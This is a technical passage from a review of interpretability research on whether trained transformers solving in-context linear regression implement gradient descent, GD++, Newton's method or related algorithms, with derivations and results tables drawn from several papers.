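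Attacks also transferred well between transformers with 3 or 6 layers that differed only in their random seed, but transfer became progressively worse between larger ones, even though these models performed similarly on ordinary data. If all the large models computed exact OLS, every attack would transfer. The large models must therefore compute different functions, so no single algorithm with fixed settings describes them all on the altered inputs. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show whether the models use different algorithms or variants of one. For example, gradient descent with different learned step sizes could give nearly equal predictions on ordinary data and very different ones under attack.

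Training models on prompts with three attacked examples made them more robust to attacks on seven, with only a small loss of accuracy when the attacks changed inputs. Ordinary least squares (OLS) cannot gain this robustness, because its prediction always changes in proportion to a change in a label. The same architecture therefore learns different procedures depending on the training data.

### An algorithm that works only on familiar inputs

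Those who believe that transformers learn a known algorithm can reply that the models learn it only for the range of their training data, just as a pocket calculator that overflows on large numbers still adds small ones. Failure on unfamiliar inputs would then show the limits of the implementation, and the algorithm would still correctly describe what the model does within those limits.

Limiting the claim to inputs like the training data is reasonable, but it can make the claim too easy to defend. If every failure is treated as outside the claim's range, the only evidence that the transformer performs gradient descent is that their predictions agree on familiar data. Any model with low error would show the same agreement, so the limited claim needs further evidence.

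Correctly predicting how a model fails on unfamiliar inputs would be one kind of evidence that it performs gradient descent. For the single linear layer, one-step gradient descent implies a relative error of 504% when the inputs double, and divergence when the layer runs repeatedly without damping. The trained layer failed as gradient descent does in both tests. For a standard transformer, an experimenter could fit the step sizes of a multi-step method on familiar data, hold them constant, and predict the model's errors on larger inputs. A close match would support the claim that the transformer uses that method, even though both gave wrong answers.

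Another test would be to correct for the suspected limit. For the models of Naim and colleagues, an experimenter could divide all the labels by 10, run the model and multiply its prediction by 10. If this removed the error, the failure would come from the range of the labels rather than from a faulty procedure. The test alone would not identify the algorithm, since any model that is accurate on the smaller labels would pass.

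The models of Hill and colleagues could be used for a sharper test. An experimenter could generate labels from the full 20-dimensional inputs but give the transformer only the component in its training subspace. The transformer would then see familiar inputs, but with more than ten examples, no weight vector in the subspace would fit all the labels. OLS, a given number of gradient steps, and ridge regression with a given penalty would make different predictions. If the transformer's predictions closely matched those of one method, that would be evidence that it uses that method on familiar inputs, because it was never trained on labels that no linear function fits.

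## Several layers of linear attention against several gradient steps

A single linear attention layer can do little better than one gradient step, so a successfully trained layer was almost certain to match gradient descent. A stack of layers has more freedom because each layer can change both the inputs and the labels before passing them to the next. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained stacks of $K$ layers generally had a lower loss than $K$ steps of plain gradient descent with a tuned step size. Since plain gradient descent does not describe these stacks, the researchers compared them with a variant they call GD++.

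### How GD++ changes the inputs

In the one-layer construction, the value matrix erases the input part of each token, so the layer changes only the label. GD++ keeps the input part and gives it its own multiplier, $\gamma$. With zero starting weights, the value and projection matrices are

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} -\gamma I & 0\\ 0 & \eta/N\end{pmatrix},$$

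and the key and query matrices stay the same. The label entry still takes a gradient step, and each input changes to

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X^\top X)\,x_j .$$

The gradient step uses the old inputs, so the new ones matter only in later layers. If $s$ is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix $S = X^\top X/N$ and $\rho = N\gamma$, the transformation multiplies the inputs along that eigenvector by $1-\rho s$. The eigenvalue therefore changes to

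$$s' = s(1-\rho s)^2 .$$

Large eigenvalues shrink more than small ones, as long as $\rho s$ stays below 1. This makes the eigenvalues more similar, so the next gradient step can be longer without overshooting in the directions with large eigenvalues.

The two-dimensional example with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, labels 2 and 1, and the query $(0,3)$ shows the benefit of the transformation. The correct answer is $-3$, and one step with $\eta=1$ gives a prediction of 1.5. The eigenvalues of $S$ are 1.31 and 0.19. With $\gamma=0.2$, the transformation changes them to 0.30 and 0.16, and a second step of size 4.35 then moves the prediction to $-2.0$. Without the transformation, a second step of the same size overshoots to $-5.0$.

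Von Oswald and colleagues read $\gamma$ from the weights of trained models that applied one layer twice. They also recorded the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ over 10,000 tasks. The last two columns below give the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue that these ranges allow, before and after the transformation.

| Examples | Learned $\gamma$ | Eigenvalue range | Ratio before | Ratio after |
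|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.179 | about 0 to 4.6 | Very large | 5.6 times smaller |
| 25 | 0.099 | 0.097 to 7.7 | 80 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.67 to 10.8 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 2.9 to 17.2 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

These eigenvalues do not fit the paper's stated input range of $(-1,1)$. With 100 examples, inputs uniform on that range would give an average eigenvalue of 33, nearly twice the reported maximum. The eigenvalues do fit inputs uniform on $(-0.5, 0.5)$, where the average is 8.3. The values of $\gamma$ apply only at that scale, because doubling the inputs would require a $\gamma$ four times smaller.

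### Two passes through one layer

The model that applies one layer twice gives the clearest evidence for GD++. Early in training, its predictions resembled those of plain gradient descent, but they became less similar as its loss fell below that of two plain steps. It then came to agree almost perfectly with GD++ and had the same loss. After the usual rescaling, the midpoint between the trained weights and the GD++ weights also had the same loss. A model that applied one layer ten times gave similar results.

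These weights are more informative than those of a single layer because, with two passes, every entry in the two matrix products can affect the prediction. Small initial weights are therefore no longer enough to explain the entries near zero. The heat maps for a layer applied three times still show the simple pattern of GD++, in which $PW_V$ is diagonal and all its diagonal entries except the last are about the same size.

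The loss is also too low for two plain gradient steps, even if each has its own size. With ten examples in ten dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that the best two equal steps leave about 37.5% of the error from always predicting zero, and the best two unequal steps leave about 33%. GD++ with one $\eta$ and one $\gamma$ can reach about 26%. The best $\gamma$ in this calculation is about 0.18, and the trained value was 0.179. The calculation takes only the scale of the inputs from the trained model, so this agreement is stronger evidence for GD++ than a $\gamma$ chosen to match the model would be.

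### Five separate layers

A stack of five layers with separate weights agreed with GD++ only when each step of GD++ had its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$, ten parameters in all, and the agreement was then again almost perfect. The last $\gamma$ doesn't affect the prediction, because no later layer uses the inputs it changes. But interpolation with the simple scaling correction raised the loss, except for some random seeds, and von Oswald and colleagues left a better correction to future work.

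Two networks can compute the same function even when interpolating between their weights fails. Suppose two stacks each take two plain gradient steps on data whose eigenvalues are always 1 and 0.1. One uses step sizes 1 and 10, and the other uses 10 and 1. Both remove all the error, because the order of the steps doesn't matter. Their midpoint takes two steps of size 5.5, which multiply the error in the direction with eigenvalue 1 by about 20. Layers can split the same computation in many such ways, and a single scale correction per layer does not account for them. The failed interpolation therefore leaves open whether the five-layer model's weights implement gradient descent, although the successful comparisons for simpler models do not carry over to it.

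The agreement of predictions is also less informative here than it looks, because the five-layer model's loss was close to zero and any two predictors with little error must agree with each other. Von Oswald and colleagues did train the parameters of GD++ to lower the error on the task, as they did the transformer's, which makes the comparison fairer than fitting GD++ to the transformer's outputs. But if the loss were 3% of the error from always predicting zero, the cosine between the model's weight vector and that of OLS would typically be at least 0.985. A high cosine with GD++ would then be weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

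The five-layer result rules out five plain gradient steps, because even the best five step sizes leave about 17% of the error with ten examples in ten dimensions, by the same approximation as before. It doesn't rule out other fast methods, because von Oswald and colleagues compared the model only with gradient descent and GD++. They also found that a 12-layer model with feed-forward networks and four heads per layer closely resembled GD++, and hypothesised that such models approximate it. This resemblance doesn't rule out other methods either, since more layers and components make more algorithms possible.

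A tuned reference algorithm best supports a claim about mechanism when it has few parameters, a rival with the same number of parameters fits worse, and it also predicts behavior it was not tuned on. The comparison with the two-pass model does well on all three criteria. GD++ has two parameters there, two plain gradient descent steps with tuned step sizes fit worse, and GD++ also matched the model on unfamiliar inputs. The five-layer model matched GD++ less closely far from its training range, and GD++ had five times as many parameters in that comparison.

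### Why GD++ is faster than gradient descent

After $K$ plain gradient steps, the fraction of the true weight that is still missing along an eigenvector is a product of $K$ factors $1-\eta_\ell s$. It is therefore a polynomial of degree $K$ in the eigenvalue. In GD++, the eigenvalue changes from layer to layer, and the missing fraction is

$$\prod_{\ell=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta_\ell s_\ell), \qquad s_{\ell+1} = s_\ell(1-\rho_\ell s_\ell)^2, \qquad s_0 = s .$$

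Each transformation triples the degree, because $s_{\ell+1}$ is a cubic polynomial in $s_\ell$. The total degree is $1 + 3 + \dots + 3^{K-1} = (3^K-1)/2$. For five layers it is 121, compared with 5 for gradient descent. No stack of linear attention layers can have a higher degree, because each layer multiplies three token entries and so can at most triple the degree of its input.

A high degree helps only if the polynomial has suitable coefficients. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that every layer of a linear transformer maintains the weight vector of a linear regression model, and that with suitable parameters GD++ reaches an error $\epsilon$ in a number of layers proportional to $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. Newton's method has the same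 rate.

The proof uses the last layer to take a gradient step and all the earlier layers to transform the inputs. If $\rho$ is one third of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, the map from an eigenvalue $s$ to its value $s'$ after one layer is flat at the largest eigenvalue. Eigenvalues slightly below the largest then become almost equal to it, and the remaining spread is proportional to the square of the old one. If the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest starts at 10, its successive values are 4.8, 2.4, 1.5, 1.09, 1.005 and 1.00002. Progress is slow at first, as it is for Newton's method, and then very fast.

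The next table compares this version of GD++ with gradient descent when the eigenvalues can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1. It gives the largest fraction of the true weight that can still be missing when each method uses its best step sizes.

| Layers or steps | Equal gradient steps | Unequal gradient steps | GD++ with one final gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 27% | 42% |
| 5 | 37% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
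| 6 | 30% | 3.9% | 0.26% |
| 7 | 25% | 2.0% | 0.001% |

With three layers, gradient steps of unequal size do better than this version of GD++, though GD++ could improve if its earlier layers also took gradient steps. From five layers on, the difference between the methods grows quickly. In experiments with few layers, it can therefore be hard to tell an input transformation from well-chosen step sizes.

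Von Oswald and colleagues accurately describe each layer of GD++ as a gradient step on transformed data. But plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa$, and GD++ does not, so they differ more than the name "GD++" suggests. If a transformer converges much faster than plain gradient descent, this is evidence that it isn't performing plain gradient descent, but it is what we would expect if it performs GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why Fu and colleagues found that transformers perform similarly to Newton's method. Speed can count for or against the claim that transformers "perform gradient descent" only if the claim specifies which version.

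### What theory says about the best stack

Theorists know the best weights for a single layer, but Ahn and colleagues have a weaker result for several layers with separate weights. They gave each layer one matrix for the attention between inputs and another for updating the inputs. They then considered weights for which the attention matrix is a multiple of the inverse input covariance and the update matrix is a multiple of the identity. With isotropic inputs, these weights implement GD++ with separate parameters for each layer. They proved that this set of weights essentially contains critical points of the training loss, where the gradient vanishes. A critical point can be a minimum or a saddle point that training moves away from. The theorem therefore shows that training could stop at GD++, but not that training reaches it or that it is the best solution.

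*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result for looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. It shows that the best such model performs preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to the inverse of the input covariance. For isotropic inputs, it also proves that training by gradient flow brings the loss close to its minimum. But the paper fixes at zero the weights that would update the inputs, so its model cannot implement GD++. The theorem therefore identifies the best version of gradient descent within this restricted family, and doesn't show that gradient descent would remain the best choice without the restriction.

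A short calculation for two passes and isotropic inputs shows that it would not. The average squared error is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\eta s)^2\left(1-\eta s(1-\rho s)^2\right)^2\right],$$

where the average is over the eigenvalues of random sets of examples. At $\rho=0$, the derivative with respect to $\rho$ is $4\eta\,\mathbb{E}[s^2(1-\eta s)^3]$. The best step size for plain gradient descent satisfies $\mathbb{E}[s(1-\eta s)^3]=0$. Subtracting $4$ times this zero from the derivative leaves $-4\,\mathbb{E}[s(1-\eta s)^4]$, which is negative whenever the eigenvalues vary. A small positive $\rho$ therefore always lowers the loss. Once the inputs are free to change, the best plain gradient descent is no longer even a critical point, which explains why von Oswald and colleagues' model moved away from it during training.

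Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem also requires extremely long sequences, with at least 655 million examples for two passes in ten dimensions. Their experiments suggest that this requirement comes from the proof, because in five dimensions the learned preconditioner was close to the predicted one even with fewer than five examples. Models trained with two or five passes also kept improving when they ran for more passes at test time, including on inputs with a different covariance. This supports the view that they learned a repeatable step.

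Extra passes could help distinguish plain gradient descent from GD++. In plain gradient descent with a suitable step size, each pass reduces the error along an eigenvector by the same factor. In GD++ with fixed parameters, the transformed inputs keep shrinking, so each gradient step is less effective than the last, and the error falls only as a power of the number of passes.

Later papers tightened the guarantees for looped models. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the loss Gatmiry and colleagues guarantee for several steps is no better than one gradient step can achieve. It proves that with two or more passes, the best looped model is strictly better than a single layer, and that a very small loss requires no more than a number of passes proportional to $\log d$. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that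 when the examples are well-conditioned, $T$ passes can bring the error below $e^{-T/(2\kappa)}$ times the size of the query. For $\kappa=10$, this bound falls below 1% after 93 passes. This rate is typical of gradient descent. In the table above, GD++ needs only six layers for the same accuracy.

### Measured error against depth

A network's depth is useful evidence against a candidate algorithm when the network has less error than the algorithm could reach with that many layers. Vladymyrov and colleagues' results on noiseless labels allow this comparison. They trained linear transformers with one to seven layers on 20 examples in ten dimensions, with Gaussian inputs and weights. Some models had full weight matrices and others were restricted to GD++. They report the best of five runs for each.

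The reported figures appear to be half the squared error, since the one-layer value of 1.768 is almost exactly half of what theory predicts for one gradient step. Always predicting zero would then score 5, so the table divides the figures by 5. For comparison, the table also shows the error after $K$ gradient steps with the best fixed list of step sizes. In high dimensions with twice as many examples as dimensions, this error is $1/(2^{K+1}-1)$. In ten dimensions it is slightly higher, for example 0.168 instead of 0.143 for two steps.

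| Layers | Best gradient steps | Trained GD++ | Trained full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.068 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.0038 | 0.0024 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.000020 | 0.000033 |
| 5 | 0.016 | $2.3\times10^{-8}$ | $3.6\times10^{-8}$ |
| 7 | 0.004 | $5\times10^{-13}$ | $5\times10^{-13}$ |

With four layers, the trained models have about a thousandth of the error that four gradient steps would leave. No choice of step sizes can explain this, so the models do not perform one plain gradient step per layer. Between two and four layers, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each added layer, as expected of a second-order method. The gains are smaller after five layers, possibly because of limited numerical precision or imperfect training.

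GD++ does not completely describe the full models. With two layers, their error is 23% lower than that of the best GD++ model, and with three layers about a third lower. Models with diagonal weight matrices did about as well as the full models. Their advantage over GD++ must come from two terms that GD++ leaves out. One adds a multiple of the labels to the inputs, and the other rescales the labels by an amount that depends on their size. The four-layer full model could implement GD++ exactly but has slightly more error, so its training had not reached the optimum.

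### An exact solution in two layers

A two-layer network can also avoid iteration altogether if it has a way to divide. Two papers on simple regression, with one input, a slope and an intercept, use LayerNorm for this. With input mean $\bar x$, label mean $\bar y$, input variance $V$ and covariance $C$ between inputs and labels, least squares predicts

$$\bar y + \frac{C}{V}(x_{\text{query}}-\bar x).$$

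In the construction from *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, the first layer subtracts the means from every token. In the second layer, one head writes a very small multiple of $C(x-\bar x)$ into one entry of a token, and another writes $V$ and $-V$ into two other entries. These two entries are so much larger than the rest that the token's standard deviation is almost exactly proportional to $V$. LayerNorm divides by this standard deviation, which produces the ratio $C/V$.

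The position of LayerNorm makes this possible. Von Oswald and colleagues applied it to the tokens before attention, where it destroyed information about the inputs and labels. Here it acts on the output of attention before the network adds that output to the tokens, so the original values survive. The same design can also take a gradient step if a constant, rather than $V$, dominates the standard deviation. LayerNorm then divides by a constant, so the step size is fixed.

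Both papers report that trained networks use the closed-form solution. The first paper's construction needs many examples because the query slightly disturbs the means, and it accounts for most, but not all, of the trained network. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* removes this disturbance with a mask and finds the new construction in a trained network, after allowing for different weights that compute the same function. Training in both papers favoured such a result, because the target was the least squares prediction rather than the true label, and an $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, favours simple constructions. The results show that training can find a direct solution, but not how often it would do so without these training choices.

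Depth alone would be only weak evidence. With standard normal inputs and 50 examples, the number in the trained examples whose outputs closely followed the least squares line, the input variance typically differs from 1 by only about 20% in a sequence. Two gradient steps then leave an error of a few percent in the slope and intercept. If the variance instead ranged from 0.5 to 2 across sequences, even the best two gradient steps could get the slope wrong by up to 22%, while the closed-form solution would remain exact. The error would then be a much better test of the algorithm.

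### Labels with unknown noise

Vladymyrov and colleagues found the largest difference between GD++ and freely trained stacks on noisy labels. They drew the standard deviation of the noise for each sequence uniformly between zero and a maximum. The best predictor therefore has to estimate the noise from the examples and shrink its answer accordingly. GD++ cannot do this because, for given inputs, it multiplies the labels by the same matrix however noisy they are.

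The results for a maximum standard deviation of 3 are given as the excess over the loss of ridge regression with the true noise level.

| Method | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| GD++, 3 layers | 0.161 |
| GD++, 7 layers | 0.161 |
| Ridge regression with one fixed penalty | 0.161 |
| Ridge regression with noise estimated from the examples | 0.034 |
| The same, with two further tuned parameters | 0.023 |
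| Full linear transformer, 7 layers | 0.025 |

GD++ does no better than ridge regression with a single penalty for all sequences, and adding layers does not help. The full transformer does about as well as the tuned ridge method. The freely trained models behave much like GD++ with two layers, but with three or more they improve across the whole range of noise levels.

A network can adapt to the noise level through the term that rescales the labels, which multiplies every label by $1+b\sum_i y_i^2$, where $b$ is a learned number. Noise makes the sum larger, so a negative $b$ shrinks the prediction more when there is more noise. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that two layers are enough in a simplified case with two noise levels and very many examples, each with a very small input. There, the best predictor multiplies the gradient estimate by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard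 deviation of the noise. For standard deviations of 1 and 3, the correct factors are 0.5 and 0.1, and the expression $0.55 - 0.05\sigma^2$ gives both. GD++ has to use one factor for both noise levels, and if they are equally likely, the best choice is $1/6$.

The term that adds labels to the inputs has a similar effect, because it shortens later gradient steps when a line fits the labels poorly. Vladymyrov and colleagues also find that the updates resemble gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. They still describe the whole procedure as a variant of preconditioned gradient descent.

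This description also covers procedures that behave quite differently from GD++. In GD++ and the textbook algorithms, doubling all the labels doubles the prediction, but with the extra terms it doesn't. An experimenter could therefore detect these terms in a trained stack by rescaling the labels, without looking at its weights.

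## Layer-by-layer comparison with Newton's method in standard transformers

Stacks of linear attention layers reduce their error faster than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. In *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found the same in a standard transformer and concluded that the network runs something very similar to Iterative Newton, which builds up an approximate inverse of the examples' covariance matrix. Their main evidence is how quickly predictions improve from layer to layer. The improvement is too fast for plain gradient descent, but other fast methods fit the measurements about as well as Newton's method does.

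### A prediction from every layer

Fu and colleagues used the 12-layer softmax model and the task of Garg and colleagues, with up to 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions. The model's linear read-out makes a prediction only after the last layer, so they froze the network and trained a new read-out for each layer. The resulting 12 predictors became more accurate with depth, so the researchers could treat the layers as iterations of an algorithm.

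They measured the similarity between two algorithms in two ways. The similarity of errors is the cosine between the algorithms' error vectors, averaged over sequences. Each algorithm predicts every label in a sequence from the examples before it, and its error vector contains its errors after 1 to 40 examples. The similarity of induced weights is the cosine between the algorithms' induced weight vectors, averaged over sequences and over the number of examples.

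They compared each layer with a reference algorithm after different numbers of steps, and took the number of steps with the highest similarity as the layer's best match. The table gives the best matches for the similarity of errors, with the similarity in brackets. Ranges indicate ties. Conjugate gradient chooses each direction and step size from the data.

| Layer | Newton iterations | Gradient steps | Conjugate gradient steps |
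|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.870) | 1 (0.937) |
| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 50 (0.831) | 2 (0.923) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 50 (0.905) | 4 (0.930) |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 50 (0.946) | 7 (0.957) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 200 (0.974) | 12–18 (0.982) |
| 8 | 16–19 (0.988) | 400–1,000 (0.982) | 24–34 (0.990) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 900–1,300 (0.986) | 37–40 (0.994) |
| 12 | 21 (0.994) | 1,250 (0.987) | 36–40 (0.994) |

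From layer 3 to layer 9, the best-matching number of Newton iterations rises from 2 to 20, or three per layer. It then levels off because both the transformer and Newton's method have nearly converged to OLS. The matching number of gradient steps grows much faster, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Fu and colleagues describe the transformer's progress as linear in Newton iterations and exponential in gradient steps. A model with one head per layer started later but advanced at almost the same rate, from 3 iterations at layer 5 to about 17 at layer 10.

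The low similarities for gradient descent in layers 4 and 5 are partly due to the choice of step counts. The comparison that gives these values includes no step counts between 1 and 50, where the best match probably lies.

### What a high similarity means

The similarity of errors can be high even for a predictor that has learned nothing from the examples. Between layer 1 and a single gradient step, it is 0.954, although the cosine between their induced weight vectors is only 0.07. Both predict values close to zero, so both error vectors are close to the negated labels.

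The measure is also insensitive when both algorithms are good. With fewer than 20 examples, even the best predictor makes errors, because the examples do not determine the weights. Every method that approaches the minimum-norm solution shares these errors. Relative to always predicting zero, the squared errors add up to 9.5 over a sequence. If a predictor's additional errors add up to 0.19, nearly ten times the error of 0.02 that Garg and colleagues measured with 20 examples, its cosine with OLS is still 0.99.

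This problem does not affect the similarity of induced weights, which is slightly higher for gradient descent than for Newton's method from layer 6 onwards. In the last layer, the highest similarity is 0.978 for gradient descent and 0.974 for Newton's method. The argument for Newton's method therefore rests on the number of steps needed to reach agreement between predictors, not on the agreement itself.

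### One trend measured in two units

The linear trend and the exponential trend largely reflect the same fact. Let $r = s/s_{\max}$, where $s$ is an eigenvalue of the examples' covariance matrix $S$ and $s_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. If gradient descent uses step size $1/s_{\max}$ and Newton's method starts from $S/s_{\max}^2$, the fraction of the true weight still missing along the corresponding eigenvector is about $e^{-tr}$ after $t$ gradient steps and about $e^{-2^k r^2}$ after $k$ Newton iterations.

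After $t$ steps, gradient descent has recovered more than half of the weight in directions where $r$ is above $1/t$. Newton's method has done the same after $k$ iterations in directions where $r$ is above $2^{-k/2}$. The two methods have therefore made similar progress when $t \approx 2^{k/2}$. By this estimate, 14, 17 and 20 Newton iterations correspond to about 130, 360 and 1,000 gradient steps, close to the best matches for layers 7, 8 and 9.

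Both columns thus reflect how weak a direction can be before the transformer fails to recover it. Three Newton iterations lower this threshold by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8, so each middle layer lowers it by roughly that much. Any method that lowers the threshold by a constant factor per layer would show a linear trend against Newton's method and an exponential one against gradient descent. GD++ is one such method, and each of its early layers can lower the threshold by a factor of 2.25, about as much as 2.3 Newton iterations would.

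The figure of three iterations per layer also depends on how Newton's method starts. If it started from a multiple of the identity matrix instead of $S$, then $k$ iterations would equal $2^k$ gradient steps, and each middle layer would correspond to 1.5 iterations.

### Conjugate gradient, BFGS and L-BFGS

From layer 3 on, conjugate gradient matches the transformer's errors at least as well as Newton's method does in every row of the table. Fu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the transformer converges faster than conjugate gradient, because the number of conjugate gradient steps that matches the transformer roughly doubles with each layer. These step counts are close to the square roots of those for gradient descent, as expected from the two methods' convergence rates.

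However, the step counts for later layers are a poor guide to conjugate gradient's speed. In exact arithmetic, the method finds the OLS solution in at most 20 steps in 20 dimensions. Yet its similarity to the last layer keeps rising, from 0.987 after 20 steps to 0.994 after 40, probably because rounding errors kept it from converging within 20 steps on sequences with very small eigenvalues. After 12 steps, one for each of the transformer's layers, the similarity is already 0.975.

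Fu and colleagues also tested BFGS, which estimates the inverse Hessian from successive gradients, and L-BFGS, which saves memory by keeping only the most recent updates. From layer 6 to layer 11, the transformer's progress was linear in BFGS steps, as it was in Newton iterations, but L-BFGS was slower. The linear trend is therefore not specific to Newton's method.

The result for BFGS is also hard to reconcile with the one for conjugate gradient. A textbook theorem shows that the two methods take identical steps on a quadratic loss if both start from the same point, BFGS starts with the identity matrix, and each step minimizes the loss along its direction. The difference between their trends must therefore come from the starting matrix, the step lengths or rounding errors, so it isn't evidence that the transformer resembles one method more than the other.

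### The effect of a fixed step size

The reference version of gradient descent uses a fixed step size $\eta$, which puts it at a disadvantage. The first step of conjugate gradient, by contrast, is a gradient step whose length minimises the loss on the current examples. Its similarity to layer 3 is 0.937, compared with 0.870 for a gradient step of fixed size and 0.929 for Newton's method.

No single step size suits sequences of every length. With one example, the only non-zero eigenvalue of $S$ is the squared norm of the input, about 20, so a step size above 0.1 usually makes gradient descent diverge. With 40 examples, the best constant step size is about 0.67. A step size that works for all lengths is therefore almost seven times too small for the longest sequences. Using a larger step size for those sequences would reduce their step counts by a constant factor but would not remove the exponential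 trend.

Step sizes that vary from layer to layer would help more. In high dimensions, the squared error after the best fixed list of $K$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{N}{d}+\dots+\left(\frac{N}{d}\right)^K}$$

of the error from always predicting zero. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions this is $1/(K+1)$, or about 8% after 12 steps. Garg and colleagues' model had an error of 2%, for which gradient descent would need about 50 steps. With 40 examples, the formula gives 0.0001 after 12 steps, well below the model's error of 0.0006. The true minimum in 20 dimensions is higher, but the model's accuracy on long sequences is not clear evidence against 12 well-chosen steps.

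The accuracy at 20 examples is better evidence. Each plain gradient step needs information from all the examples, and an attention layer gathers it only once. Twelve layers therefore cannot perform 50 plain steps, whatever the step sizes.

### Inputs with very unequal variances

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiments on inputs with variance 100 in ten directions and variance 1 in the other ten. They drew these directions at random for each sequence, so that no fixed preconditioner could correct for the difference. With only 40 examples, the largest eigenvalue of $S$ is roughly 1,700 times the smallest, compared with 34 times for the original inputs.

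The transformer still performed well. Its last layer again best matched about 21 iterations of Newton's method, with a similarity of 0.988. The best match for gradient descent was 3,000 steps, the largest number tested, with a similarity of 0.986. This experiment strengthens the case against plain gradient descent and rules out gradient descent with one fixed preconditioner.

The comparison does not rule out methods that adapt to each sequence's eigenvalues. After 21 iterations, Newton's method has recovered most of the weight in directions whose eigenvalue is above about 1/1,450 of the largest. The transformer must therefore have recovered most of the weight in nearly all the weak directions too, but it could have done so with any method that converges at a similar speed.

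### Noise, more layers and nonlinear labels

With label noise of standard deviation 0.1, the transformer's progress across layers was again linear in the number of Newton iterations. Fu and colleagues applied Newton's method to $X^\top X + \lambda I$ here, which made it converge to the ridge regression solution. This test differs little from the noiseless one, because the noise variance is only 0.01 while the label variance is 20. A 24-layer model also converged at a rate similar to Newton's, so the result does not depend on having exactly 12 layers.

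They also trained transformers on labels from random neural networks with one hidden layer. The number of gradient steps that matched each layer again grew exponentially, although the similarities were lower than for linear regression. When the hidden units used tanh, predictions improved little over the first five layers and rapidly over the next few. Newton's method for inverting $X^\top X$ does not solve these nonlinear problems, so rapid improvement across layers can occur without it.

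### A recurrent network as a control

As a further comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one token at a time and stores what it has read in a state of fixed size. It had 10 layers and 5.3 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 9.5 million. They compared both networks with online gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example and chooses the step so that the new weights fit that example exactly. The similarities of errors were as follows:

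| | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Gradient descent | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

The LSTM's overall error was close to that of five Newton iterations. But when the researchers used an example the model had already seen as the query, the LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on old ones, while Newton's method after five iterations was equally accurate on both.

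The comparison shows that the measures can identify a different algorithm in a different architecture. But the table exaggerates how much more closely the transformer matches Newton's method than gradient descent, since gradient descent reaches a similarity of 0.987 with the last layer after 1,250 steps.

### What the retrained read-outs contribute

A new read-out might compute part of the answer itself. Suppose the covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and a network stores the predictions from one and two gradient steps of size 1 in separate entries of its hidden state. The first step recovers 1 and 0.1 of the true weights in the two directions, and the second recovers 1 and 0.19. A read-out that multiplies the first prediction by $-9$ and the second by 10 then recovers the weights exactly:

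$$-9(1,\,0.1) + 10(1,\,0.19) = (1,\,1).$$

This network has taken only two gradient steps, but its second layer would match the fully converged solution. When there are many different eigenvalues, a fixed combination cannot match that solution as well, but it can still make plain gradient descent look faster than it is. The gain is the same as from the best choice of unequal step sizes, which the 8% limit already accounts for. A read-out alone therefore cannot explain the transformer's accuracy at 20 examples.

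Retraining read-outs does not automatically produce a steady improvement with depth, as the LSTM shows. A new read-out on its first layer predicted as well as the full network, and later layers brought no improvement.

A linear read-out can also underestimate what a layer has computed, because training the original network never required its middle layers to store a prediction in a form that a linear map can extract. The induced weights of the first two layers are almost unrelated to those of any reference algorithm, but these layers may be doing necessary preparation, such as joining each input to its label. The step counts therefore measure what a linear read-out can extract at each layer, which may differ from what the network has computed by that point.

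### Newton's method in $k+8$ layers

Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer with $k+8$ layers can perform $k$ Newton iterations. Three layers prepare the starting matrix, each iteration takes one layer, and five more layers produce the prediction. The hidden size grows in proportion to $d$, even though the approximate inverse is a $d\times d$ matrix.

The construction avoids storing this matrix, which we can call $T$. Each token holds its input $x_j$ and the product $Tx_j$ instead. An attention layer then computes

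$$\sum_j (Tx_j)(Tx_j)^\top x_t = T(X^\top X)T\,x_t .$$

It subtracts half of this from $Tx_t$, and the feed-forward network doubles the result. The token now holds $(2T - TX^\top XT)x_t$, which is the next Newton estimate multiplied by $x_t$.

The proof's Newton layers replace softmax with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and let every token attend to every other, whereas the trained models used softmax and let each token attend only to earlier ones. The published formulas also contain a sign error that makes the two attention heads add up to the absolute value of an inner product instead of the inner product itself. Reversing the sign of one head's value matrix corrects this.

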